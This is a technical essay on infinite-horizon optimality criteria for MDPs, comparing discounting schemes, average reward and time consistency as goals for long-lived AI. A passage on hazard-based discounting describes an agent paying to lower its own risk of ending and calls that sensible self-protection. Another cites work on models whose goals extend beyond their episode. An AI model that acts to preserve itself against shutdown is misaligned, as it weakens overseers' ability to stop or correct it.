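# Which infinite-horizon optimality criteria give well-defined goals for very long-lived AI

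## Reward streams, policies and what a well-defined goal requires

An infinite-horizon optimality criterion is a rule for comparing courses of action when there is no last step at which to add up the results. Economists use such rules to compare growth plans whose effects reach every later generation. Engineers and computer scientists use them to control systems that run indefinitely, and philosophers use them to compare worlds with infinitely many people. An AI system that could act for a very long time, with no fixed stopping date, raises the same problem of deciding which of its possible futures is best.

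The obvious rule of maximising total reward fails when totals are infinite. Suppose one course of action brings a reward of 1 at every step for ever, and another brings a reward of 2. The second is better at every step, but both streams sum to infinity, so the ordinary total makes them equal (Ord, *Evaluating the Infinite*, 2025). *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) is stricter and allows no comparison between infinite values. On either reading, an agent instructed to maximise its total reward has no reason to prefer the second stream.

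Expected totals can be infinite or undefined even if nothing actually lasts for ever. Tarsney and Wilkinson note in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that the possibility of an infinite future is enough to make the expected total of every option infinite or undefined. Ord adds that even a future that is certain to end can have an infinite expected lifetime, if the chance of ending falls from year to year. A constant chance h of ending at each step gives an expected lifetime of 1/h steps. But if someone doesn't know h and considers all values between 0 and some ceiling equally likely, the average of 1/h is infinite, because the values near zero contribute without limit.

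### Markov decision processes and their reward streams

The standard model for these questions is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent observes the state of the world and picks an action. It receives a reward that depends on the state and action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Most of the theory concerns finite MDPs, which have finitely many states and actions.

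A policy is a rule for choosing actions at all future steps. It is stationary if the choice depends only on the current state. For example, an agent that owns an empty site can build a small plant, build a large plant, or wait. A small plant gives a reward of 1 at every step, starting with the step when it is built. A large plant gives 0 at the step when it is built and 2 at every later step. Waiting gives 0 and leaves the site empty. Plants are permanent. If the agent does not randomise, it has three stationary policies: build small, build large, and wait forever. "Wait nine steps, then build the large plant" is also a policy, but it is not stationary because the agent acts differently in the same state on different dates.

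Each policy produces a reward stream, an infinite sequence with one reward per step. The streams are 1, 1, 1, … for the small plant, 0, 2, 2, 2, … for the large one and 0, 0, 0, … for waiting. If outcomes are random, the entry for step t is the expected reward at that step, which is the average of the rewards in each state, weighted by the state's probability at step t under the policy. The running total after T steps is the sum of the first T entries. It goes 1, 2, 3, 4, … for the small plant and 0, 2, 4, 6, … for the large one, so the large plant is behind after one step, level after two and ahead from the third onwards.

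Developers do not train present AI systems on reward streams of this kind. In the usual MDP for a language model, as described in the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the process stops at an end marker or a maximum length. Because such an episode is finite, practitioners commonly give later rewards full weight. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) considers agents that use tools over many turns, which also receive a single reward when the interaction ends. The resulting goals may still extend beyond the episode. *Scheming AIs* (2023) observes that a model given five minutes for a mathematics problem may still care after the five minutes whether somebody solves it. The criteria are therefore best read as models of the goals a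 long-lived agent might have, not as descriptions of what current systems maximise.

### Scores and rankings

Some criteria give each stream a number. The long-run average, for instance, gives the small plant 1 and the large plant 2. Others, such as overtaking, only rank pairs of streams. Overtaking ranks one stream above another if its running total is eventually ahead and stays ahead, so it ranks the large plant above the small one.

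Ord shows that one can assign values to reward streams without averaging by using the hyperreals, which extend the ordinary numbers with infinite and infinitely small ones. The stream 1, 1, 1, … then has the infinite value ω, the stream 2, 2, 2, … has 2ω, and 0, 1, 1, … has ω − 1. Ord concedes that anyone who only wants to rank streams may as well use overtaking. Numbers become useful for saying how much better one stream is than another, or for weighing uncertain prospects.

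A ranking of pairs may also be incomplete. Jonsson (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, requires only that each stream be at least as good as itself and that the ranking be transitive (if u is at least as good as v, and v as w, then u is at least as good as w). In a version of one of Jonsson's examples, the streams are 2, 0, 2, 0, … and 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, …. Their running totals are 2, 2, 4, 4, … and 1, 3, 3, 5, …, so the stream with the higher total changes at every step forever, and overtaking does not rank them. This is different from a tie, because a small bonus would break a tie, but raising the first reward of the second stream from 1 to 1.1 still leaves these two unranked.

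A goal can apparently be well defined without being expressed as a number, even over a finite horizon. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) studies goals that consist of preferences between probability distributions over whole histories. In one example, any prospect with some chance of an unacceptable event, however small, ranks below every prospect with none. This ranking is complete and intelligible, but no assignment of rewards to steps reproduces it as an expected total, because with finite rewards a small enough chance of the event would be worth taking. The paper proves that optimal policies can exist even when no reward function expresses the goal.

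### Five tests

A goal needs to determine what the agent should do, and the answer needs to be sensible. A criterion can fail to meet these requirements in at least five ways, and we can test it for each one.

1. The criterion compares the policies that are actually available. Overtaking fails this when the agent must choose between the two alternating streams above.
2. A best policy exists. Failure: an agent may stop once, at any step n, for a one-off reward of 1 − 1/n, so stopping later is always better and never stopping brings nothing.
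3. An improvement at any single step counts. The long-run average fails, since it gives 0, 1, 1, 1, … and 1, 1, 1, 1, … the same score.
4. Plans are time consistent: a plan that is best now is still best when its later steps arrive. Someone who plans to take 11 on day 101 instead of 10 on day 100, and then grabs the 10 when day 100 comes, fails.
5. The recommended behaviour is not degenerate. It fails by "anything goes" if every option has the same infinite value, and by "never act" if preparing always beats using what one has prepared.

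The test of comparison covers only available streams because an agent does not need to rank every conceivable infinite stream. Ranking them all would be demanding, as the axioms of fair ranking will show. Jonsson points out that some criteria that cannot compare every pair of streams still compare every pair that stationary policies in a finite MDP can produce.

In Jonsson's usage, an optimal policy is at least as good as every other policy from every starting state. Studies of economic growth have often used a weaker definition, under which a policy is optimal if no other policy beats it. With the alternating streams, neither choice is optimal in Jonsson's sense, but both are optimal in the weaker sense, so the agent may choose either. That is harmless when the two are nearly alike, but a ranking that leaves many pairs of policies unranked can leave so many policies unbeaten that the agent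 may do anything. In *Infinite Ethics* (2011), Bostrom calls this condition paralysis, in which aggregative moral theories seem to imply that it is always ethically indifferent what one does.

One of Jonsson's axioms gives a sufficient condition for time consistency. It requires the ranking of two streams to stay the same when the same reward is placed before both, delaying each by one step. If an agent applies one such ranking afresh at every step, it has no reason to change its preference between two plans after receiving a reward common to both. Colaço Carr and colleagues build time consistency into their definition of an optimal policy, which must be best from every history that can occur, not just from the start.

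The test of degenerate behaviour is the loosest of the five. Never acting is sometimes right, for instance when every action does harm. It is degenerate when the agent gets rewards of 0, 0, 0, … although an available policy would have brought more at one step and no less at any other.

These requirements are hard to satisfy together. Jonsson calls the long-run average "unselective" because it ignores differences that matter, and overtaking "overselective" because it can leave the agent without an optimal policy.

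### Expectation first or aggregation first

When outcomes are uncertain, standard MDP theory averages over chance before aggregating over time. It takes the expected reward at each step and then compares the resulting streams. One could instead compare complete histories, each with its own infinite reward stream, and bring in the probabilities afterwards. The sum of expected rewards equals the expected sum over finitely many steps, but the two may differ over infinitely many.

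The clearest case is Egregious Energy, from Wilkinson's *Infinite aggregation and risk* (2020). Humanity can adopt a new fuel that brings a temporary benefit and permanent, slowly fading pollution. Nobody knows how long the fuel will take to start working, but the longer it takes, the longer the benefit lasts. Wilkinson assigns values to people or places in chronological order. The numbers below are for time steps instead, with 0 at every step for doing without the fuel.

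| Probability | Step 1 | Steps 2–3, each | Steps 4–7, each | Steps 8–15, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 2 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1/8 |
| 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Expected reward, all outcomes | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |

The pattern continues forever. The expected reward is positive at every step, and the expected stream has a finite total of 2, so a criterion that counts every improvement, applied to expected rewards, ranks using the fuel above doing without it. But in every row, each block of losses after the benefit ends adds up to −1. There are infinitely many blocks, so the running total falls without limit, and every possible outcome is infinitely worse than doing without the fuel.

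Both calculations are right. The outcome in the top row falls below zero at step 8, and the next three do so at steps 64, 2,048 and 1,048,576. At any given step, some unlikely outcomes are still far above zero, which keeps the average positive, although each of them will eventually fall below zero too.

Wilkinson rejects the fuel, arguing that an option certain to turn out worse cannot be the better choice. Another argument starts from the top row, where the gain of 2 exactly cancels the losses of steps 2 to 7, so replacing all seven entries with zeros gives an equally good outcome. If we do the same in every row, the expected reward is no longer positive at any step, and the verdict flips even though no outcome has become better or worse.

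There is also a case for the fuel, at least where the entries belong to different people. Each person's prospects look better with it, and it is odd to call a choice worse when everyone affected has reason to want it. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, show that the clash does not depend on adding up utilities or on expected value. They prove that two principles are inconsistent when combined with two weak assumptions. The principles are that an option at least as good for each individual is at least as good overall, and that an option sure to turn out better is better. The assumptions are that gains to some people can make up for losses to others, and that a better prize can make up for a smaller chance of winning it. They find every way of resolving the inconsistency quite radical.

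For a single agent, the case for taking expectations first seems weaker, since time steps, unlike people, cannot have complaints. That order remains in use because it works well in the models people usually study. With bounded rewards and a fixed discount rate, the two orders agree. They can differ even in a tiny finite MDP. For example, an agent might choose between a reward of 0 at every step and a fair coin toss at every step for +1 or −1. If we take expectations first, the two options tie because both have an expected reward of 0 at every step. If we take histories first, the coin-tosser's running total will almost surely keep crossing zero forever, so the overtaking criterion does not rank the two options.

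### Lock-in and stasis

Lock-in and stasis matter especially when an agent may act for a very long time. Lock-in is a choice or arrangement that nobody can later undo and that fixes important features of the future. Its exact counterpart in an MDP is a set of states that no policy can leave. Each plant in the earlier illustration is such a set. Stasis is a future in which the agent stops changing course, either by repeating one pattern or by waiting forever. The agent that waits forever on its empty site is in stasis but has locked nothing in, because it could build at any step. Lock-in without stasis is also possible, since a constitution that nobody can repeal may leave a society free to change in every other respect.

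Some writers on AI use "lock-in" less strictly. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) objects that a definition based on inescapable states leaves out some central cases, in which those in power could change their views and alter society but never will. It prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, on which a feature locks in when uncertainty about its long-run form drops sharply. That definition is better for forecasting, but the stricter one has an advantage for judging optimality criteria because it distinguishes what the agent can no longer do from what its criterion gives it no reason to do.

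The model itself also contributes to stasis. In a finite MDP, as Jonsson notes, the stream of any stationary policy is the sum of a repeating sequence and a remainder with a finite total. The expected rewards therefore settle into a fixed pattern under every such policy, whichever criterion selected it, though the agent may keep moving between states at random. If a criterion recommends a policy that ends in repetition, one has to check whether the criterion is responsible or whether a model with finitely many states allows nothing else.

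## Discounting at a fixed rate and at a falling rate

The usual remedy for infinite totals is to give later rewards less weight. Under geometric discounting the first reward counts in full, and each further step of delay multiplies the weight by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of a reward stream r₁, r₂, r₃, … is

V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so if no reward is larger than M in size, V is at most M/(1 − γ) in size. Every bounded stream then has a finite value, so an agent can compare any two. In the empty-site example, the small plant is worth 1/(1 − γ) and the large one 2γ/(1 − γ), so the large plant is worth more whenever γ is above 1/2. At γ = 0.95, the values are 20 and 38.

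A higher reward at any single step raises V, because every weight is positive. Plans are also time consistent, because putting the same reward c before two streams worth V and W changes their values to c + γV and c + γW, which keeps their order the same.

As Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023) recall in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, every finite MDP with a constant γ also has a best policy that is stationary, and an algorithm can find one in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. The policy can be stationary because an agent that returns to a state faces the same remaining problem as before, with all the geometric weights scaled by the same power of γ.

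Discounting gives a best stopping time even in the example where an agent may stop once, at step n, for a reward of 1 − 1/n. Waiting from step n to step n + 1 multiplies the discounted reward by γn²/(n² − 1), so waiting helps only while n² is below 1/(1 − γ). The agent should stop at step 5 if γ = 0.95, for a reward of 0.8, and at step 32 if γ = 0.999.

The discounted sum is finite only if rewards do not grow too fast. If rewards grow by a factor g per step, the discounted rewards grow by a factor γg, and the sum diverges once g reaches 1/γ. With a discount rate of 1% a year, a stream that grows by 2% a year has infinite value, and so does a stream that is twice as large in every year, so discounting cannot rank them any more than the plain total can. This cannot happen in a finite MDP, because it has only finitely many different rewards, but it can happen in a model where an agent's resources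 compound without limit.

### How far ahead a discounting agent looks

Discounting gives an agent a time scale even though it has no last step. The effective horizon is the number of steps ahead that contain half of the remaining weight. For geometric weights it is ln 2 / ln(1/γ), which is about 13.5 steps at γ = 0.95, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) instead defines a horizon that covers all but a fraction ε of the weight, which gives 90 steps at γ = 0.95 and ε = 1%. Under either definition, the geometric horizon stays the same as the agent ages.

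At 1% a year, the effective horizon is about 70 years. Year 1,000 has a weight of 1/1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00005, and the years after it hold the same fraction of the total weight. An agent that expects a reward of 1 every year forever would give up everything after year 1,000 in exchange for two extra days' worth of reward now.

Whether this counts as degenerate behaviour depends on the task. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, objects that for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead, for example, is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. He also points to results on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines whose payout rates it does not know. For any γ below 1, the policy that maximises expected discounted reward can settle on an inferior machine for good. The agent stops experimenting when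 the discounted benefit of learning more no longer outweighs the reward it gives up to learn, which may happen before it finds the best machine. A larger γ makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Blackwell optimality instead requires a policy to be optimal for every γ close enough to 1.

### Why discount at all?

Two different ideas can justify the weights. One is pure time preference, under which a reward matters less simply because it comes later. In his 1928 paper on how much a nation should save, Frank Ramsey called this ethically indefensible and attributed it to a lack of imagination. His objection is strongest when later rewards represent the welfare of later people. It is weaker when the rewards are only the agent's own, because preferring sooner rewards then wrongs nobody.

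Tjalling Koopmans gave the best-known formal case for time preference in 1960. He considered rankings of infinite streams that can be represented by a numerical score, and set four requirements. Small changes in all the rewards should change the score only slightly. Changing the first reward should change the score in at least some cases. Steps where two streams have the same reward should not affect which stream ranks higher. Putting the same reward before two streams should not change their order, which is the condition Jonsson uses for time consistency. Given a strong form of the third requirement and some technical assumptions, the score must be a sum of the rewards, or of some rescaling of them, discounted by a constant factor.

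This does not answer Ramsey, because it shows only what one must accept to have such a score. Overtaking satisfies the last three requirements without discounting, but it leaves some pairs of streams unranked and gives no score. The argument is therefore mostly about whether a ranking must be complete and continuous, and Diamond's theorem about fair rankings sharpens that conflict. Ord thinks it is premature to discount just to get rid of infinities, because discounting also changes the ranking of finite futures, which pose no such problem.

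The other justification is that the agent values later rewards as much as earlier ones but may not survive to receive them. If it has a chance 1 − γ of ending at each step, it survives t steps with probability γᵗ, which is the geometric weight. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) proves that, in an MDP, every policy's value with discount factor γ and no such risk equals its undiscounted value with that constant risk.

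If γ reflects risk, its correct value is an empirical question. An agent that discounts at 1% a year when the true risk is 0.01% is making a mistake that evidence could correct, whereas evidence could not correct a pure time preference in this way.

One limit of the hazard reading is that the equivalence holds only when the agent cannot influence the risk. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, faces a 1% chance of ending at each step, and can permanently halve this risk by giving up one step's reward. Doing so would raise its expected lifetime from 100 steps to 200, which far outweighs the lost reward. An agent with a fixed γ of 0.99 and no risk in its model would refuse, because its model includes only the lost reward. A modeller who wants the agent to protect itself sensibly has to include the risk in the MDP as a transition to a terminal state.

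Lattimore and Hutter (2011) note in *Time Consistent Discounting* that the reading also assumes nothing matters to the agent after its own end. An agent with goals for the wider world should discount only for events that end what it cares about, which may not include its own shutdown.

Lattimore and Hutter describe a proposal to drop explicit weights and leave both risk and the timing of rewards to the environment, provided that later rewards shrink enough for the total to stay finite. They find this elegant, and it allows far more complicated attitudes to time than a list of weights does. But a discount factor gives whoever controls the agent an explicit way to adjust how short-sighted it is.

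### When the hazard is unknown

A constant hazard gives geometric weights only if the agent knows what it is. Suppose the agent knows that the chance h of ending at each step is constant, but considers every value of h between 0 and 1 equally likely. For a given h it survives t steps with probability (1 − h)ᵗ. Averaged over all values of h, the survival probability is

∫₀¹ (1 − h)ᵗ dh = 1/(t + 1).

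The agent has a 1 in 2 chance of surviving the first step and a 1 in 101 chance of surviving 100. With a known hazard of 1/2, its chance of surviving 100 steps would be less than 1 in 10³⁰. The chances differ because nearly all the long lives occur when the hazard is small. Ord notes that, in general, uncertainty about a constant hazard makes the effective discount rate fall over time towards the lowest hazard considered possible.

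The expected lifetime is the sum of these survival probabilities, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which diverges. This is the infinite expected lifetime described earlier, and it arises even though the agent assigns probability 1 to the hazard h being above zero. If the agent earns 1 per step while it lasts, its expected total is also infinite.

The sum grows so slowly that its first million terms add up to only about 14.4. If the agent rules out hazards below one in a million per step and spreads its belief evenly over the rest, its expected lifetime is about 13.8 steps. The expected lifetime is infinite only because of hazards smaller than that, about which it would be hard to have good evidence.

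Other priors (beliefs held before seeing any evidence) behave similarly. Fedus and colleagues, following the biologist Peter Sozou, use a continuous hazard rate with an exponential prior of mean k and get the survival probability 1/(1 + kt). This is the hyperbolic discount function, which psychologists have fitted to the choices of people, monkeys, rats and pigeons. A uniform prior over rates between 0 and k gives (1 − e⁻ᵏᵗ)/(kt), which also falls like 1/t. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) uses a gamma prior with parameters α and β, which gives the survival probability (β/(β + t))ᵅ. The expected lifetime is finite if α is above 1 and infinite otherwise. When α is above 1, the prior density falls to zero as the hazard rate approaches zero.

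Fedus and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent ignores its uncertainty. In their small test environment, the agent chooses among several paths, where path i takes i² steps and ends in a reward of i. A hazard drawn afresh for each episode may kill the agent on the way. When the agent's prior matched the true hazard distribution, its hyperbolic estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best fixed discount factor. One fixed factor, 0.975, identified the best path but misjudged the others, so an agent using it would choose badly if that path were closed. When the true hazard distribution had a different shape from the one the agent assumed, the hyperbolic estimates had little advantage (an error of 0.235 against 0.266).

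The paper's results on Atari games are less informative about discounting. A version of a standard game-playing agent with hyperbolic discounting beat the original on 14 of 19 games, but so did a similar agent that learned values for many horizons and then acted on those from ordinary geometric discounting. The benefit seems to come from learning the additional values. Fedus and colleagues restrict their theory to episodes that end, because with hyperbolic weights even bounded rewards can have infinite value.

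### Which weights keep plans consistent

Hyperbolic discounting is better known for preference reversals. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when day 30 comes. An unknown hazard, though a popular explanation, does not account for these reversals, because an agent that updates its estimate of the hazard as it survives would not reverse its choice. An unknown hazard does explain why someone might be impatient about tomorrow and patient about next month.

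With the uniform prior, for example, the agent initially values $100 in 30 days at 100/31 = 3.23 and $110 in 31 days at 110/32 = 3.44, so it plans to wait for the $110. If it survives to day 30, it has learned that its hazard is probably low, and its chance of surviving one more day has risen to 31/32. Waiting is then worth 106.6, compared with 100 for taking the money immediately, so it keeps to its plan. It would change its mind only if it forgot the 30 days and went back to its original prior, under which it has a 1/2 chance of surviving another day and the $110 is worth 55.

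The forgetful agent weights each day by its delay, so on any date it gives the next day a weight of 1/2. The learning agent instead fixes a weight for each date at the start, such as 1/32 for day 31, and later only rescales the weights of the dates that remain. Lattimore and Hutter allow an agent to use a completely different list of weights at every age. They prove that its plans are time consistent in every environment if and only if the list it uses at each age is a multiple of the original list over the dates still to come.

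The proof considers a choice between one reward at date s and another at a later date t. The discount weights on the two dates affect this choice only through their ratio. There are rewards for which the agent's preference reverses as it ages if and only if that ratio changes with its age.

In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz showed that among weights that depend only on delay, only geometric ones are time consistent. Let w₀, w₁ and w₂ be the weights for delays of 0, 1 and 2 days. Viewed from today, tomorrow and the day after have weights w₁ and w₂. Viewed from tomorrow, the same two days have weights w₀ and w₁. The ratio between the two days' weights stays the same only if w₂/w₁ = w₁/w₀. The same holds for later days, so each weight must be the same fraction of the one before.

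Time-inconsistent weights can lead to the worst possible outcome. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that always counts the next two steps in full and nothing beyond them. It can stop now for a reward of 1/2, at the next step for 2/3, at the one after for 3/4, and so on. At the first step it plans to wait one step and collect 2/3. At the second step it could get 3/4 by waiting one more step, so it waits again. The same choice recurs at every step, so it never collects anything. An agent with a fixed final date is time consistent because its weights are tied to the calendar, but the date has to be known. Game-playing programs also often look a fixed number of moves ahead, and this seems to do them little harm. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that few games have rewards arranged this way.

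Lattimore and Hutter also show that the agent's loss, judged by its original weights, is limited by how much its weights change from one age to the next. Rounding errors in a geometric discount factor change the weights only slightly, so they cannot cause a disaster of this kind.

An agent that raises γ as it gets older, to become more far-sighted, can end up abandoning its own plans, and so can one that lowers γ. This is because the lists of discount weights for two different values of γ, such as 0.9 and 0.95, are not multiples of each other. In an example from Gan and colleagues, an agent can have 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. With a factor of 0.95 it plans to wait, since 110 × 0.95 = 104.5. One step later its factor drops to 0.75, so the delayed reward is worth only 82.5, less than the 100, and it abandons the plan.

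An agent that foresees such changes can treat its later selves as other players in a game and choose its best reply to what they will do. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this game always has an equilibrium, in which no self can gain by changing its own action. But Gan and colleagues show that deciding whether some equilibrium begins with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time. With a constant γ, the corresponding problem can be solved in polynomial time.

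### Horizons that grow with age

Weights fixed to dates need not be geometric, and this allows an agent to become more patient without becoming inconsistent. If the weight of date k is wₖ, the value of the future from date k onwards is the sum of the weighted rewards divided by the weight that remains. As long as the weights have a finite total and rewards are bounded, this value is finite. A best policy exists as well, even in the very general setting of *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), provided that the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step. (AIXI is Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent that learns about an unknown, computable world.)

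Hutter tabulates several sets of weights. The table below gives the most relevant ones and adds the universal discount, a separate proposal of his.

| Discount | Weight of step k | Weight remaining from step k | Effective horizon at step k | At step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γᵏ | γᵏ/(1 − γ) | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) | 13.5 (γ = 0.95) |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k + 1)) | 1/k | k | 1,000 |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k ln² k) | about 1/ln k | about k² | about 1,000,000 |
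| Universal | 2^(−K(k)) | not computable | grows faster than any computable function | not computable |

With quadratic weights, the weight that remains after step k is 1/k. It halves by step 2k, so the agent always looks about as far ahead as it has already lived. Hutter recommends these weights because they don't require choosing a time scale in advance. He adds that people of age k seldom plan for more than the next k years. The weights also solve the problem with slot machines, because an agent whose horizon keeps growing has reason to keep experimenting. In bandit problems, its performance eventually approaches that of an agent that knew the payout rates from the start.

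K(k) in the last row is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number k, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another. This restriction keeps the sum of the weights at or below 1. Numbers with a short description have large weights however big they are, so the year 10¹⁰⁰ counts for far more than most years of similar size. The horizon is enormous because any computable rule for turning k into a later date, however distant, adds only a fixed number of bits to the program, so the later date keeps at least a fixed fraction of the weight of date k. The drawback is that no algorithm can compute K. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), which discusses the proposal, notes that many of its own theorems cover only computable discount functions.

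With a growing horizon, the best policy in a finite MDP may no longer be stationary, even when the weights are easy to compute. Suppose that an agent with quadratic weights can repeatedly choose between a reward of 1 now and 1.5 at the next step. At step 2, the next step has half the weight of the present one, so waiting is worth 0.75 and the agent takes the 1. At step 10, the ratio is 10/12, so waiting is worth 1.25 and the agent waits. The agent planned both choices from the beginning, so it hasn't changed its mind, but it acts differently in the same state at different steps.

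Under quadratic weights, the designer must also choose the agent's starting age. A system whose clock starts at 1 when it is switched on begins with a horizon of one step, while one whose clock starts at 1,000 begins with a horizon of 1,000 steps. The designer doesn't choose a horizon directly, but the choice of starting age sets it.

Existing theory does not fully cover growing horizons. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), a theoretical paper on general learning agents, extends its results beyond geometric weights only to weights that fall faster. The effective horizons of these weights are bounded at every age, so the extension excludes the quadratic weights, whose horizons grow with age.

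### Discounted value and average reward in the long run

Hutter proves that the average reward over the first m steps, as m grows, and the discounted value of the future from step k, as k grows, have the same limit if both limits exist. This holds for any bounded reward stream and any weights that have a finite total and never increase from one step to the next. When both limits exist, the choice among such weights therefore does not affect the limiting value. The theorem applies to any environment, not only to MDPs.

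Either limit can exist when the other does not. The stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … has an average of 1/2, but with γ = 0.95 the discounted value of its future keeps alternating between 0.513 when the next reward is 1 and 0.487 when it is 0. If the runs of ones and zeros grow steadily longer, as in 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, …, the average is still 1/2, but the geometric value swings almost all the way between 0 and 1 because the runs eventually become longer than the fixed horizon. Quadratic weights give 1/2, since their horizon grows to include more and more runs.

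When the runs double in length (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, …), the average has no limit because it keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3. The near-harmonic weights, whose horizon grows like k², still give a limit of 1/2. The boundary between these cases is a horizon that grows in proportion to age. For power weights such as the quadratic ones, the discounted value has a limit exactly when the average does.

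The theorem needs the condition that weights never increase. If an agent gives zero weight to every odd step, and only odd steps have a reward of 1 while the rest have none, the discounted value is 0 but the average is 1/2. The theorem does not apply to the universal discount, which gives simple dates more weight than less simple dates before them.

A discounting agent does not always maximise its average reward in the long run. The theorem relates two measures of one reward stream and does not determine which stream the agent will choose. With γ = 0.4, the agent on the empty site builds the small plant. From then on, the average and the discounted value of its future rewards are both 1, as the theorem requires, but the large plant would have made both 2.

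### The memory a criterion needs

An agent that discounts geometrically can plan backwards because the value of a reward stream is V = r₁ + γV′, where r₁ is the present reward and V′ is the value of the stream from the second step on. A single number, V′, therefore summarizes everything after the present step. Most practical methods for solving MDPs rely on this recursion. With other discount weights, summarizing the later rewards may take more than one number.

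Under the quadratic weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, …, the streams 1/3, 0, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, … are both worth 1/6. Delaying each stream by one step, with a reward of 0 in front, lowers the first value to 1/18 and the second to 1/12. A stream's original value is therefore not enough to work out its value after a delay.

In *When Can an Infinite-Stream Evaluation Support Dynamic Programming?*, Xu (2026) proves that, if the agent has no clock and its summary of a future varies continuously with that future, the smallest number of real numbers that can summarise a future well enough for exact planning equals the rank of the Hankel matrix of the weights. This matrix is an infinite table with w₀, w₁, w₂, … in the first row, w₁, w₂, w₃, … in the second, w₂, w₃, w₄, … in the third, and so on. Its rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row can be built by adding up multiples of the others.

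The rank is 1 for geometric weights, since each row is γ times the row above. It is 2 for quasi-hyperbolic weights, which economists use to model present bias. These weights apply one extra penalty to everything after the present step and are geometric from there on. A mixture of geometric weights with K different factors has rank K.

The rank is infinite for quadratic weights. If it were finite, a fixed rule would produce each weight from a set number of earlier ones, and weights produced this way, if their total is finite, must eventually shrink at least as fast as some geometric sequence. Quadratic weights shrink more slowly than any geometric sequence, so no finite list of numbers is enough. Xu shows that this is true even in an MDP with one state and two actions, as long as policies may change over time, so the need for memory comes from the goal and not from the complexity of the world.

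The difficulty goes away if the agent knows the date. The value from date t is then wₜ times the present reward plus the value from date t + 1, so one number is again enough. An agent with quadratic weights therefore needs a reliable clock that can count without limit. A 64-bit counter that advances a billion times a second returns to zero after about 585 years. If the agent trusted that reading, its horizon would drop from centuries to a billionth of a second.

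Xu's theorem covers only exact planning, so it does not rule out approximations. Fedus and colleagues, for example, approximate hyperbolic weights with a finite set of discount factors. Such a mixture can match the quadratic weights closely for a long time without a clock. Eventually the largest discount factor dominates the others, and the agent's horizon stops growing.

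## Long-run average reward, alone and combined with discounting

Averaging weights every step equally, while discount weights with a finite total put almost all of that total on some finite stretch of the future. The average reward over the first T steps is (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)/T, and the gain of a policy is the limit of its average expected reward as T grows. On the empty site, the small plant has a gain of 1, the large plant 2 and waiting forever 0, so the large plant is best by this criterion, which requires no discount factor.

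Lee and Ryu (2026) note in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* that every stationary policy in a finite MDP has a gain. A policy that depends on the date can produce a reward stream whose average never converges. The usual convention is to score such a stream by the lower limit of its average, the lowest level the average keeps returning to.

If a stream has a long-run average, its discounted value times 1 − γ approaches that average, the gain, as the agent becomes more patient and γ approaches 1. Frobenius proved this in 1880, as Nakamura (2026) recalls in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*. For 1, 0, 1, 0, …, whose average is 0.5, the product is 1/(1 + γ), which is 0.50025 at γ = 0.999.

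### Why a best policy exists

In every finite MDP, some stationary policy has the highest possible gain from every starting state, and no policy that uses the date or the history can beat it. Neyman (2026) gives a short proof in *The Big Match Under Translation-Invariant Charges*. Let v(s) be the best gain available from state s. No action can raise v on average, because v(s) already allows for the best way of moving on from s. Neyman then finds a number H(s) for each state, built from v and the bias (the head start a policy gets before its rewards settle down), such that every action satisfies

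reward + expected H of the next state ≤ v(s) + H(s).

When we sum this over N steps, every H term cancels except the first and the last. H takes only finitely many values, so the total expected reward is at most N·v(s₁) plus a constant. A stationary policy that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1 earns at least N·v(s₁) minus a constant. When we divide by N, both constant terms go to zero as N grows.

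A related result in Neyman (2023), *Additive valuations of streams of payoffs*, takes the average along each history first and the expectation afterwards. One stationary policy's expected lower-limit average is at least as high as any policy's expected upper-limit average. The best gain in a finite MDP is therefore the same whether expectation or aggregation comes first, although that order reversed the verdict on Egregious Energy. In the coin-tossing example, the running total keeps crossing zero, but the average converges to 0 with probability 1, so tossing ties with a steady 0 under either order.

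The best gain can depend on where the agent starts. It is 2 from the empty site, but only 1 once the agent has built the small plant. This cannot happen if the agent can get from any state to any other, because it could then reach the best part of the MDP while giving up only a finite amount of reward, which does not affect the average. Many results on average reward assume a unichain MDP, in which each stationary policy ends up revisiting the same set of states wherever it starts. Dewanto and Gallagher also make this assumption. It rules out problems in which the agent's first move can lock in one of two separate outcomes. Hutter points out that some mistakes in the real world are irreversible, such as losing an arm.

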